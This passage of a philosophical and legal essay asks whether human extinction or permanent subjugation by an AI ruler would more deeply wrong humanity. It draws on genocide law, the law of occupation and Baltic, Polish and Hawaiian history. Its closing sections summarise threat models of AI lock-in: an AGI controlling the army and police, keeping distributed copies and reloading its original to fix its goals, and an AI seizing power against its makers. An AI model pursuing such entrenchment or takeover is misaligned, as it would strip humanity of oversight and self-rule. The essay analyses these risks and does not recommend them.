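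The philosopher Larry May offers a third theory in *Crimes Against Humanity: A Normative Account* (2005). He argues that a state loses its right to keep outsiders from intervening if it fails to protect its people's physical safety or subsistence. International courts, however, should normally prosecute only if humanity has also been harmed. In his view, humanity is harmed when the perpetrators choose victims for their membership of a group and treat them as interchangeable, or when a state or similar organisation takes part. The victims then stand for many others whom the perpetrators could have attacked for the same reason.

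If a world power caused human extinction, the act would easily meet May's conditions. Keeping people in comfortable custody probably would not, because they would be safe and well fed. Excluding them from government simply because they are human would be a kind of group discrimination, but May's theory is mainly about violent abuses, so extinction is the greater offence under it. May and Luban are both explaining when international prosecution is justified, not trying to rank every wrong that humanity could suffer.

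### Self-rule through many peoples

The best reply to the claim that humanity has no self-rule to lose is that humanity governs itself through its many peoples, just as a federation can govern itself while its member states make most of the decisions. If a conqueror took over every state, city and tribe at once, no human group would still govern itself.

If every people were conquered, they would lose something in common, even if a sceptic sees only a long list of wrongs to separate peoples. When one country falls to an invader, others can shelter its exiles, publish its banned books and help it regain its freedom. After a worldwide conquest, nobody would have anywhere to flee. The existence of free peoples somewhere is a public good that benefits even people living under dictators. On Raz's account, humanity could have a joint right to that good.

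The comparison with a federation is not exact, because a federation has common institutions and humanity has almost none. Many peoples already do not govern themselves, and a worldwide AI ruler might be an improvement for the subjects of a cruel dictator. But if people everywhere lost self-rule, humanity would also lose what Bales calls its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. That influence does not require a central government, just as a language changes through its speakers' choices without a committee directing it.

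This reply gives good reason to think that subjugation can wrong humanity as a whole, but not that it is the deeper wrong, because extinction would destroy every free people and everyone who might found a new one.

### When the ruler is not responsible

If an AI system is not morally responsible for what it does, extinction or subjugation by AI might seem to wrong nobody, like extinction by an asteroid.

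The immediate cause of a disaster need not be the wrongdoer. If engineers knowingly build a weak dam above a village, they wrong the villagers when it bursts, even though the water is not responsible. Claudia Card, in *Environmental Atrocities and Non-Sentient Life*, similarly defines evils as having two causally linked components, wrongdoing and harm. She thinks evils usually differ from other wrongs in the depth of the harm, not in the perpetrator's motives. On this view, developers who recklessly release an AI system that destroys humanity could do something as evil as people who destroy humanity out of hatred.

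Catriona McKinnon (2017), in *Endangering Humanity*, proposes a new international crime of "postericide", defined as intentional or reckless systematic conduct that is fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity. Because the offence lies in creating the danger, a court could convict someone before any catastrophe happened, which matters since no court would exist after extinction. Developers who pressed ahead despite strong evidence that their system might kill everyone would be plausible offenders. The proposal does not cover people whose conduct risks only a permanent and comfortable tyranny over humanity.

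Responsibility could also be widely shared. A company's directors might ignore warnings, a government might waive safety rules to beat a rival, and investors might demand speed. Under List and Pettit's theory, the company and the government can be responsible as groups, as well as the individuals within them. But if everyone involved had taken all reasonable precautions and the disaster was unforeseeable, it might not have wronged anyone.

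An AI ruler might itself be responsible. List and Pettit think that agency alone is not enough for personhood, so a robot could be an agent without being a person. For them, personhood depends on being able to take on obligations, honour them and recognise those of others, whatever the entity is made of. A superintelligence that made binding agreements with governments and understood what they required could therefore count as a person and be responsible for breaking them. Someone who thinks that responsibility requires consciousness or feeling would want further evidence.

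Whether the AI is an agent matters more to the wrong of subjugation than to the wrong of extinction. In *Republicanism*, Pettit holds that only an agent can dominate. People who depend on a river that might flood are vulnerable, but the river does not dominate them. If an AI ruler were no more of an agent than a river, subjugation would lack the relationship of ruler to ruled that seemed to make it a distinctive wrong, but extinction would still take away just as much.

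Yet an agent may be able to dominate without being morally responsible. The subjects of a king who is too mad to answer for his acts are still at his mercy, though they can blame the courtiers who keep him on the throne. An AI that pursued goals and controlled people's lives would be like the king if it could not be blamed, and people could blame its makers instead. After the makers died, there might be nobody left to blame, although people would still be living under the AI's rule.

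### What would settle the question

Two of the disagreements are philosophical, and no discovery about AI would resolve them. One is whether a group can have claims that are not ultimately its members' claims. The other is whether a being must be able to make choices to have rights. The joint account requires us to assume the least, because under it humanity could be wronged even if the answer to both questions is no. To rank the two wrongs on that account, we would need to know whether people's shared interest in human self-government is stronger than their interest in there being future generations at all.

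Whether humanity is an agent depends partly on its institutions, which can change. If governments created a body that could set common rules for AI and enforce them everywhere, humanity would come closer to acting as a single agent. Anyone who later subjugated humanity could then deprive it of a common government.

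## How the law treats genocide, conquest and occupation

No treaty deals with the extinction or subjugation of humanity as a whole. But states have written detailed rules, most of them in the twentieth century, about destroying a people and about ruling one without its consent. If those rules treat one wrong as worse than the other, that is some evidence about which would more deeply wrong humanity.

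### The right of conquest and its end

In Grotius's time, a distant state that had defeated the islanders in a formal war could lawfully have sent its administrator and kept the island for good. In *On Empire Over the Conquered*, a chapter in the third book of *The Law of War and Peace*, Grotius writes that a conqueror takes over all the rights of the defeated ruler, or of the people if the state was a republic. He can sell the territory or leave it to his heirs. He can also dissolve the conquered state and make it an appendage of his own, as the Romans did with their provinces. How much the conquered kept depended on the victor's generosity. Grotius mentions conquerors who left a nation no iron except its farm tools, and others who forced a nation to change its customs and language.

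The old law was just as permissive about killing. Elsewhere in the same book, Grotius reports that armies could kill enemy subjects with impunity, including women and children. He adds that the law let captors enslave prisoners so that they would have a reason to spare them. By this reasoning, subjugation is the lesser evil for each prisoner, but that does not show which of the two wrongs a people more. Grotius did not think everything the law left unpunished was right. He advised victors to kill sparingly and, where it was safe, to let the conquered keep governing themselves.

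States abolished the right of conquest in stages. Members of the League of Nations promised in 1919 to respect one another's territory and independence. In the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, states renounced war as an instrument of national policy. After Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, the United States refused to recognise the conquest. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter (1945) forbids the use of force against any state's territorial integrity or political independence. In 1970, the UN General Assembly declared that states must not recognise territory taken by force as lawfully acquired.

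A state can still seize territory and control it for decades without ever lawfully owning it, because other states usually refuse to recognize its title. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, the UN Security Council declared the annexation void. In October 2022, 143 states voted to condemn Russia's attempted annexation of four Ukrainian regions, and five voted against.

### The vote on cultural genocide

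In December 1946, the General Assembly described genocide as denying entire human groups the right to exist, as homicide denies an individual the right to live. It added that genocide deprives humanity of what those groups contribute. Article II of the Genocide Convention, adopted two years later, lists five acts, including killing members of a group and preventing births within it, but does not list taking away a people's government.

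An earlier draft also included an article on cultural genocide, which covered banning a group's language and destroying its libraries, schools, museums and places of worship. Pakistan's delegate argued that cultural genocide was the goal and physical genocide only the means, much as Card later described murder as an extreme route to social death. Denmark's delegate replied that it would show no sense of proportion to put the closing of libraries in the same convention as mass murder in gas chambers. Other delegates thought protection for minorities' cultures belonged in a human rights treaty, and some feared being accused over their own assimilation policies. On 25 October 1948, the Assembly's legal committee voted to remove cultural genocide from the draft by 25 votes to 16, with four abstentions.

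Article II does include the forcible transfer of a group's children to another group, where they survive but grow up as members of a different people. A ruler who raised every human child in machine customs might seem to do the same thing, although it is doubtful that AI systems are "another group" in the Convention's sense.

The vote shows that most delegates saw physical destruction as distinct from cultural destruction, and many saw it as much worse. It doesn't show what they thought about gentle foreign rule. The rejected article was about language, religion and culture. The administrator protects all three, so he would not have broken it either.

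### What it means to destroy a group

The drafters did not define "destroy", so courts have had to decide whether someone can intend to destroy a group while letting most of its members live. The leading case arose from the Srebrenica massacre of July 1995, in which Bosnian Serb forces killed more than seven thousand Bosnian Muslim men and boys and expelled the women, young children and elderly. In 2001 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted General Radislav Krstić, one of the commanders. The judges held that genocide requires an intent to destroy a group physically or biologically, so attacking only the culture that gives a group its identity does not qualify. They added that burning a group's mosques or homes can still be evidence of that intent.

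The International Court of Justice, the UN court that decides disputes between states, took the same view in 2007, when Bosnia sued Serbia. It accepted that Serb forces had deliberately destroyed much of the Bosnian Muslims' heritage, but held that this was not one of the five listed acts. It also held that driving a group out of a territory is not necessarily the same as destroying it. The journalist Amos (2026) recounts in *THE COURT FINALLY SAID THE WORD* that the Court found Serbia had failed to prevent the Srebrenica massacre but had not itself committed genocide. In 2015, when Croatia and Serbia accused each other of genocide, the Court found no genocide by either side, again relying on the decision to leave cultural genocide out of the Convention.

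German courts read the word more broadly. Nikola Jorgić, a Bosnian Serb who had lived in Germany for many years, led a paramilitary group in the Doboj region of Bosnia in 1992. A Düsseldorf court convicted him of genocide in 1997 for crimes that included the killing of 22 villagers, among them elderly and disabled people. It held that intent to destroy the region's Muslims as a social unit, with a distinct character and sense of belonging, was enough for genocide, even without intent to kill them. Germany's Constitutional Court upheld this reading in 2000, reasoning that the law protects a group's social existence. In 2007, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Jorgić could reasonably have foreseen this interpretation, but it did not rule that it was the best one.

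Mohamed Shahabuddeen, one of the appeal judges in Krstić's case, took a position close to the German one. He thought the Convention requires the five acts to be physical or biological, but not the intent. On his view, someone who kills a group's leaders so that the survivors will scatter and stop being a group could be guilty of genocide, while someone who only bans its language could not.

The lawyer Deen-Racsmány (2026), in *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal “Intent to Destroy”*, argues that the International Court of Justice should not have relied on criminal law's rule of strict interpretation to adopt the narrow reading. That rule protects defendants from being imprisoned under a law nobody could have foreseen, but a case between states cannot send anyone to prison. The Court should therefore interpret the Convention as it would any other treaty. It should begin with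 the text, which says "destroy" without limiting the word to physical destruction, and turn to the drafting history mainly when the text is unclear.

This is a good criticism of the Court's method, but if the word had a wider meaning for states than for individuals, a state could be responsible for a genocide that no individual could be guilty of. Neither reading covers the administrator, because he has carried out none of the five acts, whatever he intends toward the islanders as a group. The dispute would matter much more for a ruler who killed a few thousand people in order to break humanity's institutions and communities permanently. That might be genocide in Germany, but it probably would not be by the standard in Krstić's case.

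### The Gambia v. Myanmar

On 19 November 2026, the Court found for the first time that a state had committed genocide. The Gambia had sued Myanmar in 2019 over its army's "clearance operations" against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026), the Court found that at least ten thousand people died, more than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh, and about 392 villages were partly or wholly destroyed. It voted nine to six that Myanmar had acted with intent to destroy a substantial part of the Rohingya population.

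In its judgment on the *Application of the Genocide Convention* (2026), the International Court of Justice considered evidence of intent that included discriminatory laws, hate speech, sexual violence and attacks on children. The judges also considered the razing of Rohingya villages together with the organised resettlement of other communities on the land, which resembles the second phase of genocide in Lemkin's broader account.

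The Court nevertheless distinguished genocide from expulsion. Khaled Elmahmoud explains in *Displacement, Destruction, and Restitution* (2026), a post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, that forcible displacement is not in itself an act of genocide. It can become one if it causes grave and lasting mental harm, for example by separating families, destroying homes and leaving people unable to return for years. But the Court did not accept that Myanmar had imposed conditions of life capable of physically destroying a substantial part of the group.

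The six dissenters agreed that Myanmar's forces had committed serious abuses. But they thought a wish to expel the Rohingya or punish them collectively could also reasonably explain the evidence. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the international lawyer Marko Milanovic summarises their complaint that the majority blurred the line between genocide and ethnic cleansing. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, agree that the Court's approach makes the two hard to tell apart, and doubt that this will necessarily strengthen the Convention.

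Milanovic argues in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the Court kept essentially the same definition of genocidal intent but became more flexible about evidence. The Court also clarified that a state can have several aims at once, so an army that wants both to defeat rebels and to destroy the population they come from still commits genocide. If Milanovic is right, the judgment makes genocide easier to prove but does not extend the crime to rulers who keep a people alive and have no wish to destroy it.

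The Court ordered Myanmar to let the Rohingya return safely, to restore or replace their property, and to report on its progress within two years. Human Rights Watch's *International Court of Justice Judgment in Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) explains that neither side can appeal the judgment. Myanmar's government called it unfair and a "great disappointment", according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026). By Amos's count, about 1.2 million Rohingya still live in camps in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh.

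### Why occupation must be temporary

The law of occupation treats a foreign army as the temporary caretaker of territory that still belongs to someone else. Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, an occupier must restore public order and, unless absolutely prevented, respect the laws already in force. It cannot make the inhabitants swear allegiance. It may use public land and buildings but must preserve them.

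Occupation must be temporary because permanent occupation would amount to conquest. An occupier's authority comes from its control and the needs of the war, and neither gives it a right to the territory. Under Article 47 of the Fourth Geneva Convention (1949), protected inhabitants keep the Convention's protection even if the occupier annexes the territory, changes its government or makes a deal with local officials. Otherwise, an occupier could annex the land, declare the occupation over and stop treating the inhabitants as protected.

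The law sets no fixed deadline for ending an occupation. In its July 2024 advisory opinion on the Palestinian territories that Israel has occupied since 1967, the International Court of Justice said that an occupation's length does not by itself make it unlawful. But it found, by eleven votes to four, that Israel's presence had become unlawful because Israel had annexed land, asserted permanent control and continually frustrated the Palestinian people's right to self-determination. It called on Israel to leave as rapidly as possible. Three dissenting judges wrote that unlawful policies do not automatically make an occupier's whole presence unlawful, and that the majority had given too little weight to Israel's security. The opinion is not binding, but it directly addresses an occupier's attempt to rule permanently.

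The opinion also describes a harm to a people beyond the loss of its government. The Court held that self-determination protects a people against acts that disperse its population and undermine "its integrity as a people". So an occupier can damage a people as a group without committing genocide.

Colonial rule was a separate legal problem, since colonies were not usually under military occupation. In December 1960, the General Assembly adopted resolution 1514 by 89 votes to none, with nine abstentions, including those of Britain, France, Portugal and the United States. It declares that "alien subjugation, domination and exploitation" deny fundamental human rights. It also rejects an argument often made by well-meaning colonial officials, that their subjects were not yet ready to govern themselves, by stating that poor political, economic or educational preparation "should never serve as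 a pretext for delaying independence".

A superintelligent ruler could make the same argument with far more justification, because it really might govern better than people could. But under the resolution, a people doesn't forfeit independence by being badly prepared to govern itself. This principle would apply to humanity as well, although nobody in 1960 was thinking of a ruler with such a large advantage. The ruler's defenders could cite the word "pretext" and reply that the states of 1960 were condemning a dishonest excuse, not a true claim, but the resolution does not deny that some peoples were badly prepared.

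International law allows benevolent rule by outsiders if it is temporary. After Indonesian forces withdrew from East Timor in 1999, the Security Council gave a UN mission all legislative and executive power there. The head of the mission could make law much as the island's administrator does. The main difference is that the administrator has announced he will never leave, whereas the mission organised elections and handed over power in May 2002.

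### Domination as a crime

Most laws on foreign rule bind states and do not make the ruler a criminal. The main exception is the Apartheid Convention of 1973, which makes it a crime to commit certain inhuman acts in order to establish and maintain one racial group's domination over another and systematically oppress that group. These acts include murder, torture and measures that keep a racial group out of a country's political, social, economic and cultural life.

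Under the Convention, therefore, a ruler can commit a serious international crime against a group it intends to keep alive. South Africa's white government depended on black labour and did not want the black population to disappear. A permanent human ruling class that used AI to control everyone else might commit this crime if the rulers and the ruled were different racial groups. An AI ruler is not a racial group, and a kind one could deny oppressing anyone.

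In 1991 the International Law Commission, a body of experts that drafts rules for states to consider, proposed a broader offence in its draft code of international crimes. The offence would have applied to leaders who established or maintained by force "colonial domination or any other form of alien domination" contrary to a people's right to self-determination. Several governments objected that it was too vague, and the Commission left it out of the final code in 1996. The final code kept the crime of aggression. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, aggression covers invasion, forcible annexation and the military occupation that follows an invasion. Leaders who conquer a people can therefore be punished for the attack, but ruling the people afterwards is not a crime in itself.

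By contrast, the poisoner of the wells would be guilty of genocide if he meant to destroy the islanders as a group, and of extermination, a crime against humanity, whether or not he had that intent. Criminal law thus treats the destruction of a people more severely than mild rule over one. This is only modest evidence that extinction is the deeper wrong, because lawmakers also choose offences for practical reasons. It is easier to prove that somebody poisoned a well than that somebody denied a people its proper political status.

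### Whether the law ranks the two wrongs

The best-known ranking comes from the UN tribunal for Rwanda, which called genocide "the crime of crimes" in 1998 when it sentenced Jean Kambanda, prime minister during the genocide of the Tutsi, to life imprisonment. But in 2001, in the case of Clément Kayishema and Obed Ruzindana, the tribunal's own appeal judges held that there was no hierarchy among the crimes in its statute and that any of them could carry the same sentence. A UN commission on Darfur wrote in 2005 that crimes against humanity could be as serious and heinous as genocide.

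In 1946, the Nuremberg tribunal called aggressive war "the supreme international crime", reasoning that it contains the accumulated evil of all the others. The judges were explaining why starting a war is so serious when it leads to every other atrocity. They were not comparing conquest with extermination, so they did not rank conquest as the worse of the two.

A *peremptory norm* is a rule of international law that no state may set aside by treaty or otherwise. In 2022, the International Law Commission published a list of eight examples, including the prohibitions of genocide, aggression, slavery, apartheid and crimes against humanity, as well as the right of self-determination. The Commission did not rank them or claim that the list was complete. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void. A treaty to exterminate a people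 or keep them in permanent subjection would therefore be void.

The shared status doesn't show that the two wrongs are equally deep, because the law can prohibit two acts without exception even if one is far worse. The list does show that states may not treat foreign domination as a minor matter that good administration can excuse.

The Court came closest to weighing political independence against mass destruction in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. It accepted that these weapons could destroy all civilisation, and held that using them would generally be unlawful. But it could not decide whether a state might use them in an extreme case of self-defence, when its survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this part of the opinion, which passed on the president's casting vote. "Survival" meant the survival of the state, which could disappear while its people lived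 on. The Court's indecision therefore suggests that the law does not clearly place the existence of humanity above the independence of a state.

In March 2026, the General Assembly tried to rank atrocities explicitly by declaring the trafficking and enslavement of Africans "the gravest crime against humanity". UN News' *UN resolution urges reparations for slavery's 'historical wrongs'* (2026) gives the vote as 123 to three, with 52 abstentions. Argentina, Israel and the United States voted against. Lederer (2026) of the Associated Press reports that the resolution also calls for reparations and the return of cultural objects to their countries of origin.

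Several of the objections were to ranking atrocities at all. The American delegate said ranking diminished the suffering of victims of other atrocities, NY Carib News reports. Kariuki, in the *UK Explanation of Vote on the Declaration of the trafficking of enslaved Africans*, said there should be no "hierarchy of historical atrocities". Britain also argued that states cannot owe reparations for acts that were lawful when they committed them. Speaking for Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland, Crepet (2026), in *Explanation of Vote on UN General Assembly A/80/L.48*, said the word "gravest" had no basis in international law and could weaken protection against other equally atrocious crimes.

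The resolution gives only limited support to the view that subjugation can be worse than extermination. Slave traders wanted living captives, but the trade also killed enormous numbers of people, broke up families and tortured survivors, so it was nothing like comfortable custody. Kariuki noted that the African states behind the text told other governments it was a political declaration, not a legal document. The resolution shows that most governments are willing to put a form of subjugation at the top of a moral ranking, and that many of the others do not think such rankings should exist.

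### Applying the rules to humanity

The Genocide Convention protects national, ethnic, racial and religious groups, and humanity is none of these. The appeal judges in Krstić's case called genocide "a crime against all of humankind", but they meant that everyone loses something when one group perishes. Someone who set out to kill every human being would destroy every nation and religion, and a prosecutor could argue that he intended to destroy each of them. The defence could reply that he did not attack the Poles or the Rohingya "as such", because their nationality or ethnicity did not matter to him. An AI system that used up the resources people needed, without aiming at their deaths, would be even further from the definition.

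McKinnon's proposed crime of postericide, conduct fit to bring about humanity's near extinction, would fill this gap because it treats humanity itself as the object of the offence. Recklessness would be enough, so a prosecutor would not have to show that the accused wanted anybody to die. The proposal therefore suits disasters caused by haste or greed better than a law designed for crimes of hatred does. But a court would have to decide when a risk of extinction was serious enough to count, and experts disagree widely about such risks.

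Adding the crime to the Rome Statute would not make it universal. The new crime would cover a member state's nationals and territory only if that state accepted the amendment, and the United States and China, where most of the leading AI companies are based, are not members. The International Criminal Court can try only human beings, so it could convict the people who built or released an AI system but not the system itself.

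A matching crime of permanently subjugating humanity would closely resemble the offence of alien domination that the International Law Commission abandoned, and would be just as hard to define. Governments would have to decide how much power a machine or its owners could hold before the rest of humanity had lost control. This difficulty may explain the law's greater attention to mass death better than a considered view that gentle domination is a lesser wrong.

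Existing law is more helpful on whether a conquered people still exists. Grotius thought that a people ends when it loses its self-government to an outside power. Modern law treats a people under foreign rule as still existing, with a right to self-determination that lets it demand that the ruler leave. The Court described that right as inalienable in 2024, after 57 years of occupation. If lawyers treated humanity the same way, AI custody would be a continuing wrong to a group that still existed, and it would not become lawful however long it lasted.

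But a people's protection depends heavily on other peoples. Foreign governments refuse to recognise a conquest, judges from other countries rule on it, and sometimes an outside force makes the conqueror withdraw. East Timor held on to its claim through 24 years of Indonesian rule, partly because the UN never accepted the annexation and Portugal kept raising the matter abroad. After a worldwide takeover, humanity could have an equally good claim, but there would be no outsiders to press it.

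## Whether a subject humanity could regain self-rule

Some conquered peoples have regained self-rule after fifty years of foreign rule, and some after more than a century. If humanity could do the same, subjugation, unlike extinction, would leave open a future in which it governs itself again. But the peoples who regained self-rule all lived in a world with powers other than their conquerors.

### How a conquered people's rights revive

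Grotius extended to nations the Roman rule of postliminium, under which a captive who came home regained his former rights. In *Of the Right of Postliminium*, he sets two limits that matter for humanity, one of which concerns surrender. People who surrendered under an express agreement cannot claim the right, because agreements are binding even with an enemy, but people who surrendered without one keep the right in full.

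The second limit is that occupied land goes back to its former owners only once someone expels the enemy. Grotius dates the expulsion from the moment the enemy entirely loses "free and open access" to the land.

The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel asked in *The Law of Nations* (1758) whether a nation could regain its former condition after an enemy had conquered all of it. He answered that if the people had stopped resisting only because they were too weak, they were oppressed but not truly subdued, and they returned to their former condition when an ally freed them. The ally could expect a reward but could not keep the country. If they had accepted the conqueror as their lawful ruler, and he treated them as subjects and not as enemies, their old state had ceased to exist. A people that freed itself also regained its rights, as Portugal did in 1640 when it threw off the Spanish kings who had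 ruled it for sixty years.

Vattel's test favours kind conquerors. If the island's administrator were brutal, the islanders would go on hating him and keep their claim. Because he is kind, they may come to accept him within a few generations, and would then lose it. Comfortable AI custody could extinguish humanity's claim in the same way.

Under modern law, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by an unlawful threat or use of force (Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, 1969, Article 52). This rule would protect a humanity that was forced by such means to sign away its independence, but it would be less help to one that had gradually handed its decisions to machines because they made better ones.

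### Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania

The three Baltic states had been independent for about twenty years when Soviet troops occupied them in June 1940. In July the occupiers held elections with a single approved list of candidates, and the new parliaments asked to join the Soviet Union, allowing Moscow to claim that the countries had consented. On 23 July the United States announced that it would not recognise the takeover, and most Western governments never accepted the annexation as lawful. Latvian and Lithuanian diplomats kept their legations in Washington open until 1991.

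None of this removed any Soviet soldiers. Partisans fought on in the forests into the 1950s, many of them hoping for a war between the West and the Soviet Union that never came. The situation changed only when the Soviet leadership loosened its control in the late 1980s. In August 1989 perhaps two million people formed a human chain across the three countries. Soviet troops killed 14 people in Vilnius in January 1991, but the Soviet government did not crush the independence movements. After a failed coup that August, it recognised all three states.

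Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania regard themselves as the same states that the Soviet Union occupied in 1940, and most other governments agree. On that basis, Latvia brought back its 1922 constitution. Estonia and Latvia also gave automatic citizenship only to people who were citizens in 1940 and their descendants, which left out hundreds of thousands who had moved there under Soviet rule.

Free countries abroad upheld the Baltic states' legal claim to independence, sheltered exiles and gave the restored governments somewhere to turn for support, but they did not liberate them. The Soviet Union's own weakness made liberation possible. The timing also mattered, because ethnic Latvians had fallen from about three-quarters of Latvia's population in 1935 to 52 per cent in 1989. If the occupation and this decline had continued for another fifty years, Grotius might have called the inhabitants a new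 people.

### Poland and Hawaii

Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the last of Poland among themselves in 1795, and two years later they agreed in a secret article to suppress the country's name forever. Poles rebelled in 1830 and 1863 and lost both times. Free countries gave them less practical help than they later gave the Baltic states. France took in thousands of exiles, who went on writing and publishing in Polish, but no foreign government kept a Polish embassy open for a century.

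Poland's greatest advantage was that its three rulers eventually fought one another. After the First World War began in 1914, each side wanted Polish soldiers. Russia promised to reunite the Poles under the tsar, and in 1916 Germany and Austria-Hungary proclaimed a Polish kingdom. By November 1918 revolution had destroyed the Russian empire, Austria-Hungary had fallen apart, and Germany had lost the war. Poland became independent after 123 years. Lawyers have generally treated the republic as a new state rather than the old kingdom restored, although nobody doubted that the Polish people had existed throughout.

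Hawaii never regained its independence. It was a kingdom with its own treaties and diplomats when a group of mostly American and European residents overthrew Queen Liliʻuokalani in 1893, with American marines standing by. President Grover Cleveland condemned the overthrow but failed to reverse it. In 1897, when there were only about 40,000 Native Hawaiians, more than 21,000 people signed a petition against annexation. The United States annexed the islands the next year anyway.

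Free powers existed outside Hawaii, but Britain, France and Japan were unwilling to quarrel with the United States over the islands. Britain and France had recognised Hawaiian independence in 1843, and Japan protested against the planned annexation but later withdrew its protest. When residents voted on statehood in 1959, settlers and their descendants far outnumbered Native Hawaiians, and independence was not on the ballot. In 1993 Congress apologised for the kingdom's overthrow but did not restore it. Hawaii's people elect senators and a governor, so they have a voice in government, but nobody with the power to restore the kingdom's self-rule has wanted to.

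These three cases don't prove a general law, but they suggest that free outside powers don't guarantee recovery, since there were plenty in Hawaii's case. The two successful recoveries depended at least as much on the rulers' rivalries and weaknesses as on outside powers. Portugal in 1640 fits this pattern, because Spain was fighting both France and a revolt in Catalonia.

### When there is nobody outside

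An outside power also affects whether people resist. The Spectator (1964) contrasts the French, Norwegian and Polish resistance to the Nazis with the Germans who conspired against Hitler. Resisters in the occupied countries could think of themselves as soldiers in a war that their governments-in-exile and allies were still fighting. The German conspirators had no government-in-exile or allies, but they acted anyway, and their attempt to kill Hitler in July 1944 failed.

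While Germany was still in ruins, Karl Jaspers concluded from its experience that an established dictatorship could never fall from within. In a passage that Printculture's *Spoken in 1945* reproduces from *The Question of German Guilt*, he imagines a dictatorship like Hitler's arising in America. Germany had been lucky to have enemies who could free it, but if the English-speaking world became a dictatorship, "there would no longer be an outside, nor a liberation".

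That last claim is too strong. Portugal's own army officers brought down its dictatorship in 1974, and the Soviet Union dissolved without a foreign invasion. Jaspers generalised from Nazi Germany, where only invasion ended the regime. He qualified his fear by saying that nobody can enslave humanity for ever, but he found this a very distant comfort. He compared it to Plato's remark that in infinite time everything possible will happen somewhere.

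Sidney Hook made a more detailed argument in 1962 against people who wanted the West to give up its nuclear weapons and resist a Soviet occupation afterwards. Hook gives three reasons why resistance would fail:

- The underground that fought Hitler did so while some countries were still free or still hostile to him.
- A Communist dictatorship organises an underground of its own, the better to destroy the real one.
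- A government with the only nuclear weapons on earth could order a community to hand over its resistance fighters or face immediate destruction.

The second has a precedent in Poland, where the secret police ran a false resistance command between 1948 and 1952 that took money and agents from Western intelligence services. On the third, Hook predicts that people would reuse the arguments for disarming as arguments for giving up the fighters. They would tell the fighters that resistance was hopeless and that true heroism meant surrendering to save the women and children. Hook (1962) also considers the suggestion that fighting Hitler made sense because a free world could survive him. He believed that people in 1962 still had reason to expect a free world to survive. Nobody would have such a reason under a ruler who already held the whole world.

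All three of Hook's reasons concern a secret armed underground, but the peoples of eastern Europe mostly recovered their freedom in other ways. Solidarity, the Polish trade union, had some ten million members in 1981, far too many for anyone to hand over to the authorities. The Soviet state also depended on its subjects' work, so strikers had some power, and destroying a city would have meant losing its workers. Hook's third reason is therefore weaker than it looks when the ruler is human, though it regains much of its force when the ruler is an AI that gets nothing from human labour.

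### How an AI ruler could last

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman worked out an AI version of the argument in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the intellectual work people can do. They do not predict that anyone will use it to fix the future in place, but they argue that it would make this possible. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill summarises how a power that already dominated the world might go about it:

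1. It trains an AGI to understand a constitution, however complicated, and to have the enforcement of that constitution as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI control of the army and police, or builds every military and police machine to obey the constitution. These machines also watch for anyone trying to build disloyal ones.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident can destroy it.
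4. It reloads the original from time to time to check that later versions have kept the same goals.

MacAskill compares the fourth step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such an institution could very probably pursue its goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

Russell hoped that people would in time reform or sweep away any tyranny. MacAskill answers that the causes that used to end tyrannies may disappear. In the past, dictators died and their successors had other ideas, subjects rebelled, new inventions upset the balance of power, leaders blundered, and foreign rivals attacked. An AI need not die. MacAskill suggests that if Stalin had been able to copy his mind, every member of the Politburo, the army and the police could have been a copy of him. A society that had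 already discovered nearly everything would face few surprises from technology, and a world government would have no foreign rivals.

The subjects could also change. MacAskill expects that a ruler with advanced technology could choose what its future subjects want, including subjects born to human parents. The ruler would then need no secret police, because nobody would wish to rebel. Vattel's test would also favour the ruler, because people designed to accept a ruler would do so sincerely.

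A ruler does not need all of this at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to secure another twenty, and then use those twenty to secure forty more. The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone had built an institution that could last for ever.

These arrangements would not necessarily disempower people permanently. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the influence people have now from the chance that they will lose it for good. People under a harsh but unstable AI might have almost no influence but a good chance of regaining it. People in a rich democracy that relied on machines for its important decisions might keep every formal right to change course but become less and less able to do so. Sienicki and Sienicki do not consider delegating decisions a disaster as long as people can still change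 the objectives, rules and powers they have handed over.

### Reasons to doubt the lock

Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* concedes that the blog's own case for societies that stay stable for billions of years was "pretty hand-wavy" and rested on no thorough technical report. *AGI and Lock-In*, published later, supplies much of the missing detail, but it mainly shows that lock-in is feasible, which doesn't settle whether anyone would bring it about.

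*Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) describes a case of escape velocity in which rulers get better at holding power while their wish to hold it stays the same. When MacAskill repeated the idea in a forum post, a reader named Jacob Watts pointed out that it assumes this wish will last. Real rulers sometimes lose it. By 1989 many Soviet officials no longer believed in the system they were running. MacAskill accepts that even a world dictator might reflect and give up power, but he thinks this is less likely than for leaders who face open criticism. An AI that regularly checked itself against a stored original would be even less likely to change its mind, if the checks worked.

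An AI's methods of making its rule permanent might not work. If the AI took over against its makers' wishes, that would show how hard it is to control what a more capable mind will want. The AI would have the same difficulty with any successor more capable than itself. It could avoid the problem by making only exact copies of itself, and without rivals it would lose little by not improving. So this objection is strong if several powers are competing, but much weaker if one AI rules the world.

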